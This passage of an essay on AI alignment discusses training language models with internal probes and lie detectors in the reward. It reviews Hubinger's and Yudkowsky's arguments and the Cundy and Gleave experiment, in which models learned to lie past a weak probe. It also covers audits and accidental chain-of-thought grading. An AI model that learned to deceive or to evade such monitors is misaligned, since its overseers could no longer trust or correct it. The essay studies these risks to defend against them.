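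Byrnes is more hopeful about a design based on the human brain. People seem to find it rewarding to believe that a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must depend on something inside its learned model of the world. He thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. The reward depends on a reading of the beliefs but changes only the desires, so it doesn't directly push the beliefs into a form the reading would miss.

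In a language model, the same training signal can change any of the weights. Commenters on Byrnes's post suggest applying the reward only to weights that hold desires, but nobody knows whether a network has such weights or could be trained to have them. The suggestion resembles Christiano's idea of using separate gradients for acting and explaining, and has a similar gap. Byrnes concedes that if the agent happens to try a deceptive plan that the reading misses, the reward will still train it to repeat that plan.

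### Before the agent has anything to hide

A related dispute is whether inspection can work against a model that is already trying to defeat it. Sceptics imagine an overseer and a deceptive model of about equal intelligence. The overseer can't understand the weights directly, so a transparency tool converts the network into a description. To be useful, the description has to be much shorter than the network, so the tool has to select what to include. If the tool is less intelligent than the model, it may leave out the one detail that matters. The overseer, however intelligent, will then approve the model because it judges only the description.

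Suppose a network that recognises cars processes night-time pictures differently from daytime ones. A tool that summarises the network might sensibly omit this as a routine adjustment for lighting. But if developers plan to use the network only at night, the night-time branch could contain behaviour that never appeared in training. To know that the branch matters, the tool would need to understand how people will use the network. A tool that understood that much could report whether the model was deceptive, and the overseer would have nothing to do. The sceptic therefore prefers to train a single system end to end to detect deception, with no readable description in between. This approach has the difficulties that Hubinger saw in training debaters to detect deception.

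Hubinger agrees that there is little hope of catching a model that is already plotting against its inspectors. He thinks an overseer that has to judge an arbitrary finished model has already lost, so he wants to use inspection tools during training to keep the model from becoming deceptive. The overseer would watch for a loss of myopia, which he thinks has to come before deception, and intervene while the model still has no reason to hide anything.

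The sceptic assumes that inspection starts after the model has become deceptive and understands the inspection tools, and that the overseer is as capable as the model but the tools are not. Hubinger assumes that inspection starts while the model is harmless and that deception develops slowly enough for an inspection to catch its first signs. His overseer has to be more capable than the model at each inspection, but only has to recognise the problems that training could produce from a model it already trusts. The sceptic thinks Hubinger is too pessimistic about inspecting finished models, and that an overseer trained end to end could still catch a deceptive one unless the agent were much smarter than the overseer.

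Hubinger's plan to inspect a model early, before it becomes deceptive, looks better to me than trying to outwit a deceptive model. But Yudkowsky's argument still applies, because it doesn't depend on the model having a motive to deceive. If developers penalise early signs that a model is losing its myopia, as relaxed adversarial training would, they also select for any loss of myopia that their tools can't detect.

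### Training with a lie detector in the loop

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when a reading of a model's internal computation influences its reward (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*). They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says no. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background facts.

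They simulated a developer with two kinds of labellers. Cheap labellers prefer the deceptive answer unless someone alerts them to the lie, while expensive ones always recognise it. The procedure had three steps:

1. The expensive labellers judge 5% of the examples, and the researchers use these to train a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B.
2. The probe checks the remaining answers. If it flags one, an expensive labeller reviews it. Otherwise, the cheap labellers decide.
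3. The researchers train the model on the resulting preferences.

A truthful answer scored 1, a lie the probe caught scored −1, and a lie it missed scored 2. The simulated labellers chose between two answers with probabilities based on these scores, so they preferred a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time. The paper puts the figure for a caught lie at 5%, but its formula gives about 12%.

Undetected lying therefore always paid best. If the probe catches a fraction t of lies, an agent that lies without regard to the probe can expect

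−1 · t + 2 · (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

which is less than the 1 it would get for the truth whenever t is above one third. Above that point, lying pays only if the agent can learn which lies the probe will miss.

### When the model became honest

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns only from the fixed pairs of answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a separate reward model, trained on the labellers' preferences, scores them. This lets the model explore different answers and learn which ones score well. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

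| Training method | Lies the probe caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied in about 22% of its answers, partly because some of the background facts included instructions to lie. Two of the three models therefore became more honest than the original. With GRPO, the model changed abruptly from honesty to deception as the probe caught fewer lies. The paper gives different figures for where this happened, all between 60% and 75% of lies caught, and below that range the model lied more than 85% of the time. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the probe got worse and stayed under 25% for realistic probes.

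A limit on how far the model could drift also mattered. GRPO maximised

reward − β · KL

where KL measures how much the model's word probabilities have moved away from those of a reference model, and β sets the cost of moving. When the probe caught about 70% of lies, a high β brought lying close to zero, while with β below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the probe caught about 90%, β made much less difference. The limit helped because the reference model was fairly honest to begin with, and it would presumably not help if the reference model were deceptive.

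A more accurate probe may help partly because it leaves the reward model fewer missed lies to learn from. Of about 60,000 lies, a probe that catches 95% misses 3,000, while one that catches 57% misses 25,800. With fewer examples, the reward model is worse at telling missed lies from caught ones. When the researchers trained a more powerful reward model on the exact values of the answers, the agent needed a more accurate probe to become honest. A probe that is good enough for one training process may therefore be inadequate for a stronger one.

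One variant saved money by skipping expert review and treating every alarm as a lie. It worked about as well as the version with review when the probe caught between 80% and 90% of lies. Above 90%, lying seemed to increase again, possibly because the growing number of false alarms on honest answers gave the reward model more information about the probe. These results are preliminary, and much of the increase came from a single training run.

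### How far the result extends

The experiment is good evidence that training with an internal reading doesn't always teach evasion, but it tests only part of Yudkowsky's argument. The probe read the original model's activations while that model processed answers already in the dataset, and the researchers used its readings only to label those answers. The agent in training could gain by writing different answers, but not by changing its own internal states. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer penalised the agent's current activations, which would push the agent to change those states.

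The evasion was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% probe scored just under the alarm threshold but still well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but also raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, a training method with little exploration, a strong limit on drift from a trusted model, and extra monitors that are not used in training. These conditions have drawbacks. The probe had to flag over 10% of honest answers to catch more than 99% of lies. Methods with more exploration usually produce better models, and developers of reasoning models have been loosening the limit on drift.

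It is also unclear whether the conditions get easier to meet as agents get larger. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a model with 1 billion weights to 0.995 on one with 70 billion, which suggests that larger models represent deception more clearly. But larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, so they may learn to exploit missed lies even when there are fewer of them. Training runs on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights showed no clear trend. All the results come from one dataset with simulated labellers, and the test questions closely resembled those used in training.

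### Keeping a reading for the audit

Developers can avoid direct pressure on a reading by training the agent on its outputs and using the reading only to check the result, never to set a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders this way in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

The drawback of keeping the overseer's findings out of training is that the agent can't learn from them. In the plagiarism example, an overseer that knew which book the agent had copied would have to reward the copy as if it were original, then report the copying at the end of training. This gives up the solution that informed oversight was meant to provide. It also leaves the developers with a model they can't release and no direct way to correct it.

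Retraining until a model passes an audit is also a form of selection. Suppose one training run in five produces an honest model and the rest produce deceptive ones. The audit passes every honest model and misses 5% of deceptive ones. Out of 100 runs, 20 honest models and four deceptive ones would pass, so a model that passed would have about a 17% chance of being deceptive. If only one run in 50 produced an honest model, that chance would be 71%, even though the audit would be equally accurate and its result would never have been used as a reward.

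This pressure is much weaker than that from a reward. A developer who retrains five times acts on five verdicts, while each GRPO run in the lie-detector experiment used 150,000 scored answers. The pressure also depends on how developers respond to a failed audit. Simply retraining selects for models that pass, and comparing training methods by how often they set off the alarm does so more systematically. Finding and removing the cause of the problem can raise the share of honest runs, which in the example would cut the risk from 71% to 17%. But even a careful repair might remove only the part of the problem that the audit can detect.

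Developers could use some readings to compare training methods and save the best ones for a final check. The final check is useful only if it fails in different cases from the others. Two probes trained on the same examples would probably miss many of the same lies, so a model selected to pass one would often pass the other.

### What developers say they do

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe monitoring and audits. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic needs interpretability to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment and to investigate its causes. eWeek reports in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that OpenAI runs activation classifiers alongside automated investigators, and halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If an alarm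 stops a training run and developers change the training before restarting it, they are applying some of the indirect selection described above, even though the alarm doesn't add the reading to the reward.

No major developer appears to have published an explicit rule on whether internal readings may be used to set rewards. FAR AI, where Cundy and Gleave work, has asked companies to be more open about how they detect and reduce deception in training. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), it argues that detectors that remain reliable under optimisation could help produce aligned models as well as monitor them, but adds that "the research is not there yet".

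Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more willing to intervene. It wants to break a model into parts with known meanings, predict what each piece of training data would teach the model, and change what the model learns from it. Developers would be choosing which lessons the model learns, rather than penalising a bad thought after it appears. But if they understand only some of the parts, the model could still learn unwanted lessons in the others.

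Developers can break even a clear rule by accident. They have often tried to keep the chain of thought out of the reward for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic mistakenly exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller one had also affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI made a similar mistake in training some of its recent models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of how this affected monitorability.

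Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have built a process to catch most such errors in a couple of person-weeks. One check is to change only the reasoning text and see whether the reward changes. Developers could test a reserved probe similarly, by changing its score and checking that the reward stays the same.

Another approach is to train for readability without a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, much as Christiano's bonus rewarded an informative report. The reward uses no labels or detector, so the model has no particular detector to learn to evade. It improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. In models without this problem, it also helped probes predict unsafe responses. However, the method rewards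 the written reasoning, and a model could write informative text while leaving out something that affects only its later behaviour.
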